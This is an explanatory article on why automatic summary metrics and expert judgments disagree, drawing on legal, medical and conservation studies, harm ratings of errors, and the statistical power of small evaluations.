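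The students preferred GPT-4's summaries most often, and often ranked them above the syllabuses, but their factual accuracy was only about level with that of the syllabuses. The fine-tuned Mistral was the least accurate, with at least one error in roughly a fifth of its summaries. In one, it wrote that a trial court had ruled for a prisoner on death row and found the Texas death penalty scheme unconstitutional, when the court had rejected all his arguments.

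ROUGE and BERTScore give lower scores for any departure from the syllabus, even an improvement, and higher scores for copying it. Summaries from Justia, another legal website, scored 0.97 on ROUGE-1 because they copied much of their text from the syllabuses, so the researchers left them out of the comparison.

Length also helped the fine-tuned model's ROUGE score. The syllabuses averaged 750 words, the fine-tuned model's summaries 447 and GPT-4's 321. GPT-4 had higher ROUGE-1 precision (71.2 against 63.3), but the fine-tuned model had higher recall (43.1 against 37.1) and a higher F1. Summaries with higher ROUGE-1 scores tended to rank better with the students for including relevant information (a correlation of 0.54) but worse for excluding irrelevant information (−0.28).

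Heddaya and colleagues also tried the LLM judge G-Eval, which gave GPT-4 Turbo the highest or joint highest score on every criterion, matching the students' overall preference. But the judge was itself a GPT-4 model and may have favoured summaries from a similar model. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, human summaries scored 0.09 points higher than GPT-5.4's on conciseness when GPT-5.4's ratings of its own summaries were excluded, and 0.01 points lower when they were included. Although G-Eval picked the same overall winner as the students, it followed their rankings for relevant information on individual opinions less closely than ROUGE did.

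### Matching phrases with the wrong content

An unsuitable reference can't explain every disagreement. In *Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations*, Wang, Otmakhova and colleagues (2023) had people and metrics compare summaries with the same references, and the rankings still differed. Six systems generated conclusions for Cochrane's systematic reviews of medical research from the abstracts of the studies in each review. The reference was the review's original conclusion.

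Two annotators with undergraduate training in biomedicine checked about 600 summaries. They judged whether each one matched the reference on population (who was studied), intervention (what was tested) and outcome (what was measured), together known as PIO. They also noted the direction of the evidence, meaning whether the treatment helped, harmed or made no difference. Separately, five raters chose which of two summaries reflected the reference more accurately. All five knew biomedical language technology, but only one had biomedical training.

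The table ranks the systems from 1 (best) to 6. The last column gives the share of each system's summaries that contain its most repeated eight-word phrase.

| System | ROUGE | BERTScore | People: PIO | People: direction | People: overall | Repeated phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITTC-1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 19% |
| ITTC-2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 65% |
| BART-large | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 23% |
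| LED-base-16k | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 9% |
| BART (baseline) | 6 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 59% |
| SciSpace | 2 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 56% |

The raters ranked SciSpace last, although BERTScore ranked it first. According to the paper's abstract, metrics ranked systems in the opposite order from people in many cases. The ranks in the table roughly support this for PIO, with Spearman correlations of −0.66 for ROUGE and −0.77 for BERTScore. For overall preference, correlations of only 0.03 and −0.20 show no clear relation. With six systems, even a correlation of −0.77 could be due to chance.

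The results for single summaries are stronger evidence because there are many more of them. Agreement on PIO correlated at −0.01 with ROUGE and 0.02 with BERTScore, so the metrics gave almost no information about whether a summary described the right patients and treatment.

Stock phrases help to explain why experts and automatic scores disagree. For four of the six systems, the most repeated phrase was "there is insufficient evidence to support the use". No phrase of that length appeared in more than 1.5% of the human-written conclusions. The systems had picked up such phrases from the conclusions they were trained on, not from the studies they were summarising.

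Suppose the reference is "There is insufficient evidence to support the use of metformin in pregnant women". A summary that says "There is insufficient evidence to support the use of insulin in older men" has the wrong drug and the wrong patients, but it scores 77% on ROUGE-1 because it shares 10 of 13 words with the reference. A summary that says "Trials do not yet show whether metformin helps during pregnancy" is correct but scores 9%.

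The stock phrase also states a finding, so a system that uses it routinely will often report the wrong one. Ranking the systems by how often they repeated their most common phrase gives almost the same order as ranking them by how well they reported the direction of the evidence, with a correlation of 0.94. ROUGE didn't penalize the repetition, and ITTC-2, which repeated itself most, scored highest. The baseline repeated itself nearly as much but scored lowest, so repetition doesn't guarantee a high score either.

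Wang and colleagues also built PIO-Overlap to measure the content that these metrics missed. It extracts the populations, interventions and outcomes (PIO) from the reference and the generated summary, then calculates the share of those in the reference that also appear in the summary. Its correlation with the annotators' PIO judgments was 0.36 for single summaries, and its ranking of the systems matched theirs except that fourth and fifth place were swapped. Like MEDCON, though, it doesn't distinguish a claim that metformin works from a claim that it doesn't.

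All six systems are older than today's language models, which may make different mistakes. A newer study of medical summaries, *Leveraging Hierarchical Organization for Medical Multi-document Summarization* (2025), found much better agreement when GPT-4 judged summaries against the paper abstracts. GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 0.63 with human judgments of coverage and 0.55 with those of factuality. Several metrics designed to detect factual errors still did poorly.

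### Background knowledge counted as error

People often add outside knowledge when they write summaries. Bendahman, Pinel-Sauvagnat and colleagues (2025), in *Not all Hallucinations are Good to Throw Away*, note that legal experts rely heavily on it to put the people and institutions in a document into context. A checker that compares summaries only against the source counts these additions as errors, even when they are true.

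*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* shows how this can change the winner. It compares human summaries with those of five 2026 models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. The raters were crowd workers rather than experts, but their scores on 20 practice texts had to be close to a specialist's. Four claim-checking methods, including FActScore, also scored the summaries. The table gives the average of these four scores when claims were checked only against the source.

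| Collection | Human summaries | Five models, average |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese novels | 0.843 | 0.780 |
| Research papers rewritten as news (SciNews) | 0.689 | 0.741 |
| News from several articles | 0.816 | 0.751 |
| Scientific talks | 0.798 | 0.734 |
| EU legislation | 0.850 | 0.787 |

On SciNews, all five models beat the human writers, but crowd workers who rated a subset of 24 texts scored the human summaries 0.37 points higher for faithfulness than the models' on a five-point scale.

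SciNews pairs research papers with news articles for the general public, in which journalists explain what specialists take for granted. If a paper reports haemoglobin levels, the article may mention that haemoglobin carries oxygen in the blood. The paper leaves this out because specialists already know it, so the checker finds no support for the claim.

The researchers then let the same four methods search the web as well as the source. For example, a journalist's summary might make ten claims, seven from the paper and three that are true background, while a model's summary makes eight from the paper and invents two. Checked only against the paper, the model's summary scores 80% and the journalist's 70%. With outside evidence, the methods can also confirm the journalist's background claims but not the model's inventions, so the journalist's summary scores 100% and the model's stays at 80%.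 In the study, the human score on SciNews recovered to about the level of the other collections, and human summaries led on average under all four methods.

Checking claims against web evidence also has problems. The human summaries in SciNews are published news articles, so a search for one of their claims may return the article itself and make the claim look confirmed. A claim about what one paper found could also pass because a different paper found it. Web searches also can't confirm details about individual patients, such as a patient's temperature.

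The right test also depends on the task. Only the SciNews prompt invited explanations. The prompts for the other four collections prohibited adding anything from outside the source, so an outside addition to those summaries is a mistake even if it is true. Evaluations are more informative when they report separate shares for claims supported by the source, claims supported only by outside evidence, and claims supported by neither.

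SCALE rated the physicians' handoff notes as less supported by the source than the model's, though the reviewers considered the physicians' notes more correct. Hartman and colleagues explain that physicians often draw on knowledge that isn't in the source notes. A doctor who has examined the patient may know things that appear neither in those notes nor on the web.

### One score standing in for the rest

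An accuracy score can be correct and still favour a less useful summary. In *Avoid being misled by single metrics when evaluating AI-driven evidence summaries*, Madhavapeddy (2026) describes a preprint he wrote with Radhika Agrawal, Sadiq Jaffer, Alec Christie and others. They gave four models 520 questions from people who work in nature conservation. Each model searched a database of conservation studies, decided what to read and wrote a summary. The researchers then scored about 24,000 statements from the summaries.

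Three different models came first, depending on the measure. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate, with over 90% of its statements supported by the sources it had read. But it ran less than half as many searches as the others, read the fewest pages and wrote the shortest summaries. It found about half of the relevant evidence, while Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Kimi K2 found 65% to 73%.

One question was about the benefits and harms of prescribed fire (fire that land managers start on purpose) in North American forests. Gemini described the effects on amphibians accurately and with correct citations, but it left out the evidence on young and mature trees. A forester who relied on its answer would have missed essential information, with no sign in the text that anything had been left out.

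The disagreement here is between two measures, but experts and a metric can disagree in the same way when the experts judge completeness and the metric judges accuracy. Candidate B, too, was accurate but incomplete. Gemini's omissions are harder to catch because the model never opened some of the relevant studies. Even metrics that look for missing facts, such as those of Dejl and colleagues, would overlook these omissions if they searched only the pages the model had read. They need to start from everything in the database that is relevant to the question.

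Averages can hide a similar problem. Kimi K2 cited sources for nearly every statement in some summaries and for fewer than half in others, so its average describes neither well. Madhavapeddy recommends reporting three measures separately: how much of the relevant evidence the model found, whether its claims cite their sources accurately, and whether those sources support the claims. The four models are from 2025. Newer ones may search more thoroughly, but a high accuracy score wouldn't show whether they do.

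### When the experts may be wrong

Experts make mistakes too, so a disagreement doesn't by itself prove that the metric is wrong. Crowd workers can also make mistakes, as the hotel highlights showed.

Agreement between raters gives a first indication. Wang and colleagues' two annotators gave the same answer about the outcome in only 36% of the summaries they both checked, so a metric that disagrees with them about outcomes may not be wrong. On the direction of the evidence they agreed in 90% of cases, and ROUGE's correlation with their judgments was still only 0.01. That failure is hard to blame on the annotators. But raters can also agree because they share a mistake, so the disputed claims themselves need checking:

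1. Pick summaries on which the experts and the metric disagree strongly, and a random sample on which they agree.
2. Split each summary into claims, and list the key facts it should contain.
3. Give these to another expert who doesn't know the earlier verdicts, and ask for the passage in the source that settles each one.
4. Count how often the experts were right and how often the metric was.

The random sample matters because the experts and the metric can both miss the same error. Heddaya and colleagues checked every summary in which a student had reported a mistake against the court opinion, and found real errors by both models. They didn't check the summaries the students had passed. GPT-4's errors were subtler than Mistral's. In one summary, it wrote that the Court had rejected a state's interest in preserving the flag as a symbol, when the Court had assumed for the sake of argument that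 the interest was valid. If the students overlooked other errors like this, GPT-4 was less accurate than their counts suggest.

For the handoff notes, the disagreement could be resolved by checking the statements in the physicians' notes that SCALE found unsupported. The reviewers saw no safety risk from hallucinations in any of their 150 ratings of these notes. If the treating doctors or later records confirmed the statements, the reviewers would be right and the metric would have lacked the evidence. If many were false, the reviewers would have been too lenient with their colleagues.

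Checking the source can settle whether a fact is true or missing, but not whether it matters. An expert may mark a summary down for omitting an ultrasound when a metric doesn't, even if both detect the omission. A better test would be to give some ward doctors a summary that mentions the ultrasound and others one that doesn't, then compare how many in each group follow it up.

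## Which quality counts most with experts

If one summary is more complete and another more accurate, which one is better depends on the weight given to each quality. Researchers have four main ways to find these weights. Each measures something different, so they can give different results for the same experts and summaries.

### Four ways to find the weights

| Method | What it measures | What can go wrong |
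|---|---|---|
| Ask experts to rank the qualities | What experts think should matter | A ranking ignores how serious each fault is |
| Regress overall scores on quality scores | Which differences between these summaries went with higher overall scores | A quality that hardly varies gets almost no weight |
| Sort experts' reasons into categories | What experts noticed and chose to mention | Experts can't mention an error they didn't find |
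| Rate the harm each error could do | What might happen if nobody corrects the error | Raters have to guess, and padding hardly registers as harm |

A doctor who ranks accuracy above completeness is comparing the two qualities in general, and might still prefer a summary that misspells a street name to one that leaves out the anticoagulant. Rankings are more informative when experts compare specific faults, such as a wrong temperature and a missing ultrasound.

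### Ten headache specialists and forty summaries

For *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization*, ten specialists each answered one clinical question in 200 to 300 words, with references. Claude Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 answered the same ten questions from abstracts that a program found in PubMed, a database of medical papers. Each specialist then judged all four summaries for five questions that other specialists had answered, without knowing who wrote each summary. This produced 50 evaluations, with 200 ratings of 40 summaries.

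The specialists started from 10 points for each of the three qualities and took off one point per fault. They also rated usefulness from 1 to 10 and chose a favourite.

| Average score | Experts | Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 9.14 | 9.12 | 8.16 | 8.56 |
| Completeness | 8.86 | 8.40 | 8.26 | 7.86 |
| Conciseness | 9.52 | 9.52 | 8.76 | 8.48 |
| Usefulness | 8.14 | 7.34 | 6.60 | 6.12 |

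Evaluators preferred the expert-written summary in 26 of the 50 evaluations, about twice as often as if they had chosen at random among the four. Sonnet matched the experts on correctness and conciseness but scored 0.80 points lower on usefulness. With so few evaluations, none of its differences from the experts was statistically significant.

The paper concludes that standard scores miss much of what experts value. But Sonnet also trailed the experts by 0.46 points on completeness. Usefulness scores varied more than completeness scores, and the two gaps are similar when measured in standard deviations, at 0.39 and 0.31. Completeness could therefore explain much of the experts' lead in usefulness. Results for the other two models are consistent with this, since GPT-4o scored lower than Llama on correctness but higher on both completeness and usefulness. However, four sets of averages can't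 show that completeness was the reason, because GPT-4o was also more concise than Llama.

Equal total scores can also result from different faults. The paper gives only some of the average deductions for each type of fault, but readers can calculate the rest if the deductions add up to 10 minus the total score.

| Average points lost | Experts | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation | 0.18 | 0.58 (calculated) |
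| Invented content or citations | 0.68 (calculated) | 0.30 |
| Excessive length | 0.36 (calculated) | 0 |
| Unnecessary or repeated information | 0.12 | 0.48 (calculated) |

Most of the points Sonnet lost on correctness were for misreading the literature, while most of those the experts lost were for content that their colleagues thought was invented. Some of that content may have been unreferenced clinical opinion, which several reviewers liked. The rubric deducts one point for either a misread drug trial or an unsupported remark, so two summaries can have the same correctness score but differ greatly in value to a doctor.

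### What the specialists valued beyond the scores

The specialists often mentioned the references in their free comments. They liked major guidelines, large meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many others) and the trials that established a treatment. They disliked papers that were hard to obtain or not in English. A specialist may not want to base treatment on an obscure paper, even if the summary reports it faithfully and loses no points for correctness.

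Reviewers' comments on dosages show that the relevance of information matters as well as its quantity. One reviewer correctly identified the expert's summary but thought GPT-4o's was perhaps more useful because it gave dosing ranges. Others criticized summaries for including doses that researchers had tested but doctors don't use. Under a metric that counts facts from the source, either kind of dose would raise a summary's score.

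Reviewers also wanted synthesis, and one complained that a summary was "just listing stuff rather than making recommendations". The experiment's design may explain part of this difference, because the models worked from abstracts, while the experts could read whole papers and had an average of 22 years of medical experience.

The paper's most detailed counts cover reviewers' reasons for guessing that a person had written a summary, not for preferring it. Reviewers mentioned focus 14 times, completeness 12 times, reference quality 12 times and correctness only 3 times. Correctness is a poor clue to authorship because both people and models can write correct text, and some reviewers even took grammatical errors as a sign of a human writer. The counts therefore don't show that specialists care four times as much about completeness as about correctness.

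Reviewers correctly guessed which summary a human had written in 32 of 50 cases, against 12 or 13 expected by chance. So some may have preferred a summary partly because they thought a colleague had written it.

### Reasons for choosing and rejecting summaries

In some studies, experts explain why they chose a summary as the best or worst. For *Evaluating large language models on medical evidence summarization* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2023), six experts, one per medical field, compared summaries of 53 systematic reviews. GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT wrote three of the four summaries of each review, and the fourth was the review authors' own conclusion. The experts preferred one system mainly because its summaries were the most comprehensive and included more of the important information. They chose a summary as the worst mainly for missing information, invented statements and misinterpretation.

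Errors were thus a prominent reason for rejecting summaries, while coverage decided which summary was best. We'd expect this if experts take accuracy for granted until they find a mistake. But apparent errors didn't always rule a summary out. The experts found invented content in 28% of the review authors' conclusions and still chose them as a favourite in 34% of cases, more often than two of the three model versions. The experts saw only the abstracts, so the full reviews may have supported some of the "invented" statements.

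Coverage counted even more in *Can Large Language Model Summarizers Adapt to Diverse Scientific Communication Goals?* (Fonseca and Cohen, 2024). Two graduate students in language technology judged each of 30 sets of three summaries of scientific papers, one written by a person, one by Llama 2 and one by GPT-3.5. Coverage made up 64.1% of the reasons for choosing the best summary and 42.9% of the reasons for choosing the worst. Factual accuracy made up 9.5% of the reasons for choosing the worst, a share consistent with 6 of 63 reasons.

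The study's design made the other two qualities less likely to affect the students' choices. The students read each paper's abstract but not the paper, so they could easily miss errors, as Fonseca and Cohen acknowledge. The models were also instructed to match the length of the human summaries, which probably helps explain why conciseness made up only 3.8% of the reasons given for choosing the best summary. The students agreed on the reasons no more than expected by chance for the best summaries, and barely more than that for the worst.

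In a newer study, *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026) asked 21 emergency physicians to compare one-sentence patient histories by GPT-4o and by the treating physicians. Reviewers preferred GPT-4o's sentence in 50 of 99 cases and the physician's in 38. GPT-4o led by more on accuracy (4.18 against 3.40 out of 5) than on completeness (3.69 against 3.25).

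One reviewer who preferred GPT-4o's sentence explained that "accuracy matters even if incomplete". Those who preferred the physician's sentence often praised a detail relevant to the patient's complaint, such as an earlier infection in someone with abdominal pain. Golchini and colleagues don't report how often reviewers gave each reason. Their comparison also favours GPT-4o on accuracy, because the reviewers saw only the notes that the model had, not what the treating physicians had learned from the patients.

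### How much harm the errors could do

A harm rating shows what an error could do to a patient, whether or not the error affects anyone's preference. Such ratings are rare. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 medical summarization studies, only one of which analysed risks to patient safety.

In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 summarised 100 emergency visits. Doctors found hallucinations in 42% of the summaries, omissions in 47% and inaccuracies, meaning information that was right in the note but wrong in the summary, in 10%. One senior physician later scored every error from 0 (no potential for harm) to 7 (potential for death), and the average was 0.57.

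Adding up the paper's lists of errors gives the number of each type, and multiplying by the average harm gives a total.

| Type of error | Number | Average harm | Total harm (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 10 | 0.70 | 7 |
| Hallucination | 48 | 0.42 | 20 |
| Omission | 64 | 0.67 | 43 |

Omissions account for about 60% of the total, mainly because there were so many. The average for hallucinations is low partly because of how the researchers counted them. Fifteen of the 48 were words GPT-4 filled in where the hospital had removed text to protect privacy. Many others were follow-up instructions, often suitable for the patient but absent from the note.

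Averages and totals are poor measures of rare, severe errors. The most dangerous error, with a score of 6, was a hallucination in which GPT-4 wrote that a patient's vertigo was probably due to a stroke, when the diagnosis was migraine. Only two other errors scored 4 or more, and both were omissions. One summary left out that staff had activated the emergency response for a stroke, and another left out a measurement of eye pressure. In a total, six mild inconveniences also count the same as one case of possible severe, permanent harm, which few doctors would accept.

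Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected. The 450 model-written notes came from 18 experiments, each using the same 25 conversations between doctors and patients. Reviewers found 191 sentences with hallucinations, of which 84 (44%) were major, and 1,712 omitted sentences, of which 286 (16.7%) were major.

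Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to lead to harm. This is true of a single error, but the notes had more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations, so a developer trying to make them safer would have gained more by reducing omissions. The balance can change with the prompt. In one series of experiments, better instructions reduced major omissions from 61 to none, and the most serious errors left in the final version were two major hallucinations.

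The two studies found different types of error to be worse on average, but they also defined the errors differently. Williams and colleagues counted standard advice as hallucination, and their reviewers recorded only omissions they considered relevant to the summary. The hallucination rates are similar when counted per summary. Asgari and colleagues report hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences, or 0.42 per summary, and Williams and colleagues report them in 42% of summaries, or 0.48 per summary.

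### Why a regression can miss accuracy

A regression might make accuracy look unimportant even when one error is enough to disqualify a summary. Suppose a doctor scores 200 summaries, with 50 at each completeness score from 2 to 5. The doctor gives any summary with a dangerous error an overall score of 1 and gives every other summary an overall score equal to its completeness score.

In one batch, half the summaries at each level of completeness contain a dangerous error. In the other batch, only one summary does, and its completeness score is 3. The table shows how much of the variation in overall scores each quality explains on its own.

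| | Half contain a dangerous error | One in 200 does |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 2% |
| Completeness | 14% | 98% |

The doctor follows the same rule in both batches, but accuracy explains almost none of the variation in ratings in the second batch because 199 of the 200 summaries are equally accurate. A regression can also estimate how many points an error takes off the rating. In the second batch the estimate is two points, but it comes from a single summary and would have been four if the error had occurred in a summary with a completeness score of 5.

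If a system makes a dangerous error in 2% of its summaries, a study of 40 summaries has a 45% chance of including no such errors. In that case, the regression can't estimate a weight for accuracy, even though a hospital using the system for thousands of patients would see many of these errors.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), a regression of overall scores on ten types of error gave factual errors and inconsistencies much less weight than refusals to answer. The regression used Lasso, which shrinks weights towards zero and can drop an error type completely if it is rare enough. Raters may also have cared less about these errors, or not noticed them. *DecipherPref* (2023) inferred weights from people's choices between summaries and also found that the absence of hallucinations was not the most influential factor. Neither result shows how specialists would react to an error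 they had recognized.

*Measuring What Matters Beyond Text* (2026), a study of summaries with pictures, interprets its weights more cautiously. The pictures had little weight in the overall score, but the researchers say this reflects how much each part adds in their collection, not indifference to pictures. They support this by noting that crowd workers rated the pictures highly, but those ratings show only that the pictures were good, not that people care about them. To test that, the researchers would have to vary the quality of the pictures and see whether the overall ratings change.

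The same approach would work for accuracy. Researchers can insert known errors into some copies of a summary, give different experts different versions and compare the overall scores. This measures how much each error lowers the overall score without waiting for the error to occur naturally.

### How one impression colours every score

Regressions also rely on experts judging each quality separately, but a good or bad overall impression can influence every score, which psychologists call the halo effect. A doctor annoyed that Candidate B leaves out the ultrasound might give it 3 out of 5 for accuracy, even though everything in it is true. In a regression, the low accuracy score would then seem to explain the low overall score, when the omission caused both.

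*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* tested whether raters also mark an irrelevant answer down for other qualities. It paired a model's answer to one request with the same model's answer to a different request. The second answer was irrelevant but should have been about as factual as the first. Raters still marked it down for factual errors and for contradicting itself.

Scores that rise and fall together are hard to interpret because of the halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression of a summary influences the score for each quality. When doctors rated summaries of patients' notes in a study by Croxford and colleagues, usefulness correlated more strongly with succinctness, organization and citations than with accuracy. Doctors may find concise summaries more useful, or they may have given summaries they liked higher scores for those three qualities as well as for usefulness.

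One remedy is to have some experts give the overall scores and others score the individual qualities. The headache study's rubric also helps, because reviewers had to take off points for specific faults. But a reviewer who dislikes a summary may look harder for faults.

Replacing the experts with an LLM judge doesn't remove the problem. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) trained one model to make fewer factual errors and used GPT-4o mini to compare its summaries with those of a model trained to imitate human-written ones. Asked to consider accuracy, informativeness, coherence and readability together, the judge preferred the second model's summaries, apparently because they were more detailed.

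### Adding up scores or setting a minimum

Most scoring schemes add together the scores for each quality, so a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. Doctors deciding whether to use a summary may not accept this.

In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026), eight clinicians judged 292 pairs of Dutch hospital summaries, one by a physician and one by GPT-4o. Two clinicians scored each summary from 1 to 5 on completeness, correctness and conciseness, and said whether they would trust it for routine use. GPT-4o's summaries were less complete but more concise than the physicians', and both had a median total score of 14 out of 15.

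Both clinicians trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries but only 85.3% of GPT-4o's. They both rejected nine of GPT-4o's summaries and none of the physicians'. Twenty of GPT-4o's summaries scored 2 or less for completeness, and half of these left out the course of the patient's illness. A summary that scored 2 for completeness could still total 12 out of 15 with full marks for the other two qualities, the same as one that scored 4 for all three.

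Omissions may not explain the whole difference in trust. Mehri and colleagues suggest that recognizing the model's style may also have influenced the clinicians' trust. The clinicians also didn't have the patients' records, so they could have trusted a summary with an error they could find only by checking those records.

The three candidate summaries of the clinical note show the difference between adding scores and setting a minimum. If completeness counts for 60% and the other two qualities for 20% each, A scores 94, C 78 and B 76. C, which includes a false fever, ranks above B, which is shorter but has no errors. Giving accuracy more weight would put B ahead of C, but it wouldn't solve the problem for longer texts, because one dangerous error in a summary of 50 sentences lowers the accuracy score only to 98%.

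Under a minimum standard, a summary fails if it has any error or omission that could change the patient's care. C fails because of the temperature, and B fails because of the missing ultrasound. A passes despite its padding.

The standard has to reflect how serious each fault is. A rule against all errors would have rejected 67 of the 100 GPT-4 summaries that Williams and colleagues examined, many of them for trivial faults, while a rule against only those errors that could cause permanent harm would have rejected at most three. Experts should choose the limit before they see the results, because otherwise they could easily set it so that a favoured system passes.

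The studies suggest that experts use accuracy mainly to decide whether a summary is acceptable, and completeness and relevance to choose among acceptable ones. A serious omission can also make a summary unacceptable. Conciseness seems to matter least, but most of these studies compared summaries that were already short. It might matter much more to a doctor with two minutes to read a ten-page summary.

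## What a few dozen ratings can show

The Moscow pilot used 30 patient records, and the headache specialists made 50 comparisons. Other records or other specialists would have given somewhat different results. Confidence intervals and power calculations show how much the results might have differed.

### Confidence intervals and power

Suppose doctors score two systems' summaries of 30 records from 1 to 5, and system P averages 0.4 points more than system Q. Subtracting Q's score from P's for each record gives 30 differences. If their standard deviation is 1.2 points, the standard error of their average is 1.2 ÷ √30, or 0.22. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to each side of the average, so it runs from −0.05 to 0.85. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true difference. These ratings are consistent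 with P being almost a point better than Q on average, but also with P being no better.

The p-value in a significance test is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two systems were really equal. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) explain in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that a difference is significant at the 5% level exactly when the 95% interval excludes zero. The interval for P's lead includes zero, so the lead is not significant at that level.

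Power is the probability that a study finds a significant difference when a real one exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. To detect a true difference of δ with that power, a paired comparison needs roughly this many items:

*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) × SD ÷ δ)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Solving for δ gives the smallest difference that a study of a given size can reliably detect.

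| Items | Detectable difference, in SDs | In points, if the SD is 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| 50 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| 200 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 500 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

Two of the systems that Vasilev and colleagues tested in Moscow averaged 3.6 and 3.8 for relevance. If the differences between the two systems' scores on the same record had a standard deviation of 1.2, a study of 30 records would have about a 15% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.2 points. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 280 records.

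Small studies also exaggerate the differences they find. With 30 records and the same SD, an observed gap must exceed 0.45 points to be significant. If the true gap is 0.2 points, the result is significant only when chance makes the observed gap more than twice that size.

### How much power human evaluations have

*Revisiting the Gold Standard* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2022) measured the statistical power of human evaluations on RoSE, a collection of about 22,000 scored summaries. Crowd workers used a form of key-fact scoring, with the facts drawn from reference summaries. They agreed well, with an alpha of about 0.75.

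Even so, similar systems were hard to tell apart. When two systems differed by one or two points in ROUGE-1 recall, a study with 100 news articles had about 20% power to detect the difference, and one with 500 articles had about 50%. Recent studies typically used 50 to 100 items, which gave 80% power only for gaps above five points. These figures are rough because the calculation assumes that every pair of systems really differs and uses ROUGE as a stand-in for the size of the difference.

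High power doesn't guarantee that a study measures the right thing. For 100 of the articles, crowd workers also rated the summaries from 1 to 5, once with the article and once without it. Both kinds of rating had more power than ratings of similarity to the reference. But across 12 systems, average scores with the article correlated at 0.93 with average scores without it, and at 0.88 with summary length. The workers may largely have been expressing a general preference for longer texts. If so, a bigger study would only have detected that preference more reliably.

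### How precise a correlation is

A correlation can't exceed 1, so the interval around a high one should extend further down than up. Fisher's transformation achieves this in three steps:

1. Convert the correlation *r* to *z* = arctanh(*r*), which equals ½ ln((1 + *r*) ÷ (1 − *r*)).
2. Calculate *z* ± 1.96 ÷ √(*n* − 3), where *n* is the number of pairs of scores.
3. Convert both limits back with the function tanh.

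In the Moscow pilot, BERTScore had a correlation of 0.57 with the experts' relevance scores. This gives a *z* of 0.65. For 180 independent summaries, the margin is 0.15, and the interval runs from 0.46 to 0.66. But each record had six summaries. If scores for the same record rose and fell together completely, the study would in effect have only 30 observations, and the interval would run from 0.26 to 0.77. The right width is probably somewhere between the two. (The steps above are for Pearson's coefficient. The pilot used Spearman's, for which the margin is slightly larger, giving 0.45 to 0.67 and 0.24 to 0.78.)

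The table gives 95% intervals for other cases, again for Pearson's coefficient.

| Correlation | 6 pairs | 30 pairs | 180 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | −0.68 to 0.89 | −0.07 to 0.60 | 0.16 to 0.43 |
| 0.57 | −0.45 to 0.94 | 0.26 to 0.77 | 0.46 to 0.66 |
| 0.80 | −0.03 to 0.98 | 0.62 to 0.90 | 0.74 to 0.85 |

With six systems, a system-level correlation of 0.80 is compatible with anything from no relation to a nearly perfect one. BERTScore's system-level correlation for conciseness in Moscow was 0.74, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.97. Its correlation of 0.99 for relevance is more informative because the lower limit is 0.91. More records would make the six averages more precise, but the interval would still be calculated from only six systems.

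### Resampling systems and texts

Fisher's formula assumes that scores follow a normal distribution, which summary scores often don't. Deutsch and colleagues therefore recommend bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the study's own data:

1. Draw as many systems as the study has, at random, allowing repeats.
2. Draw as many source texts as it has in the same way.
3. Calculate the correlation from the drawn systems' scores on the drawn texts.
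4. Repeat this many times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

A researcher can also resample only the texts, but the interval then applies only to the systems in the study. Anyone who wants to use the metric on a new system needs an interval that allows for a different choice of systems.

To compare the methods, Deutsch and colleagues split the systems and texts of three collections in half. They calculated an interval from one half and checked whether it contained the correlation in the other. The table shows how often it did for system-level correlations over 1,000 random splits.

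| Method | News, 58 systems | News, 16 systems (SummEval) | News, 25 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher's formula | 72% | 87% | 85% |
| Resampling texts only | 58% | 70% | 68% |
| Resampling systems only | 76% | 81% | 80% |
| Resampling both | 82% | 98% | 94% |

The researchers took 95% as the target and concluded that resampling both works best. That target is too high because the correlation in the other half has its own sampling error, so an accurate 95% interval would contain it only about 83% of the time. Against the 83% target, resampling both is the safest choice but sometimes gives intervals that are too wide, and Fisher's formula does reasonably well on two of the three collections. Resampling only the texts gives intervals that are too narrow on all three.

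For ROUGE-2 on SummEval, resampling both systems and articles gave a system-level Kendall correlation between −0.09 and 0.84. According to Deutsch and colleagues, this means ROUGE-2 could put from 9% to 54% of system pairs in the wrong order. SummEval has 16 systems and 100 articles, far more than most studies with expert raters.

### Perfect agreement on five systems

A perfect correlation can also be weak evidence if it is based on few systems. *LLM-ReSum* reports Kendall correlations of 1.0 for LLM judges on patent summaries, but these appear to be based on only five systems.

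Five systems can be ranked in 120 orders, so a judge that ranks them at random has a 1 in 120 chance of matching the raters exactly. It has the same chance of reversing their order, so the two-sided p-value for a perfect correlation is 2 in 120, or 0.017. For six systems it would be 2 in 720, or 0.003. *LLM-ReSum* marks its perfect correlations as significant at the 5% level but not at the 1% level, which is what five systems would give.

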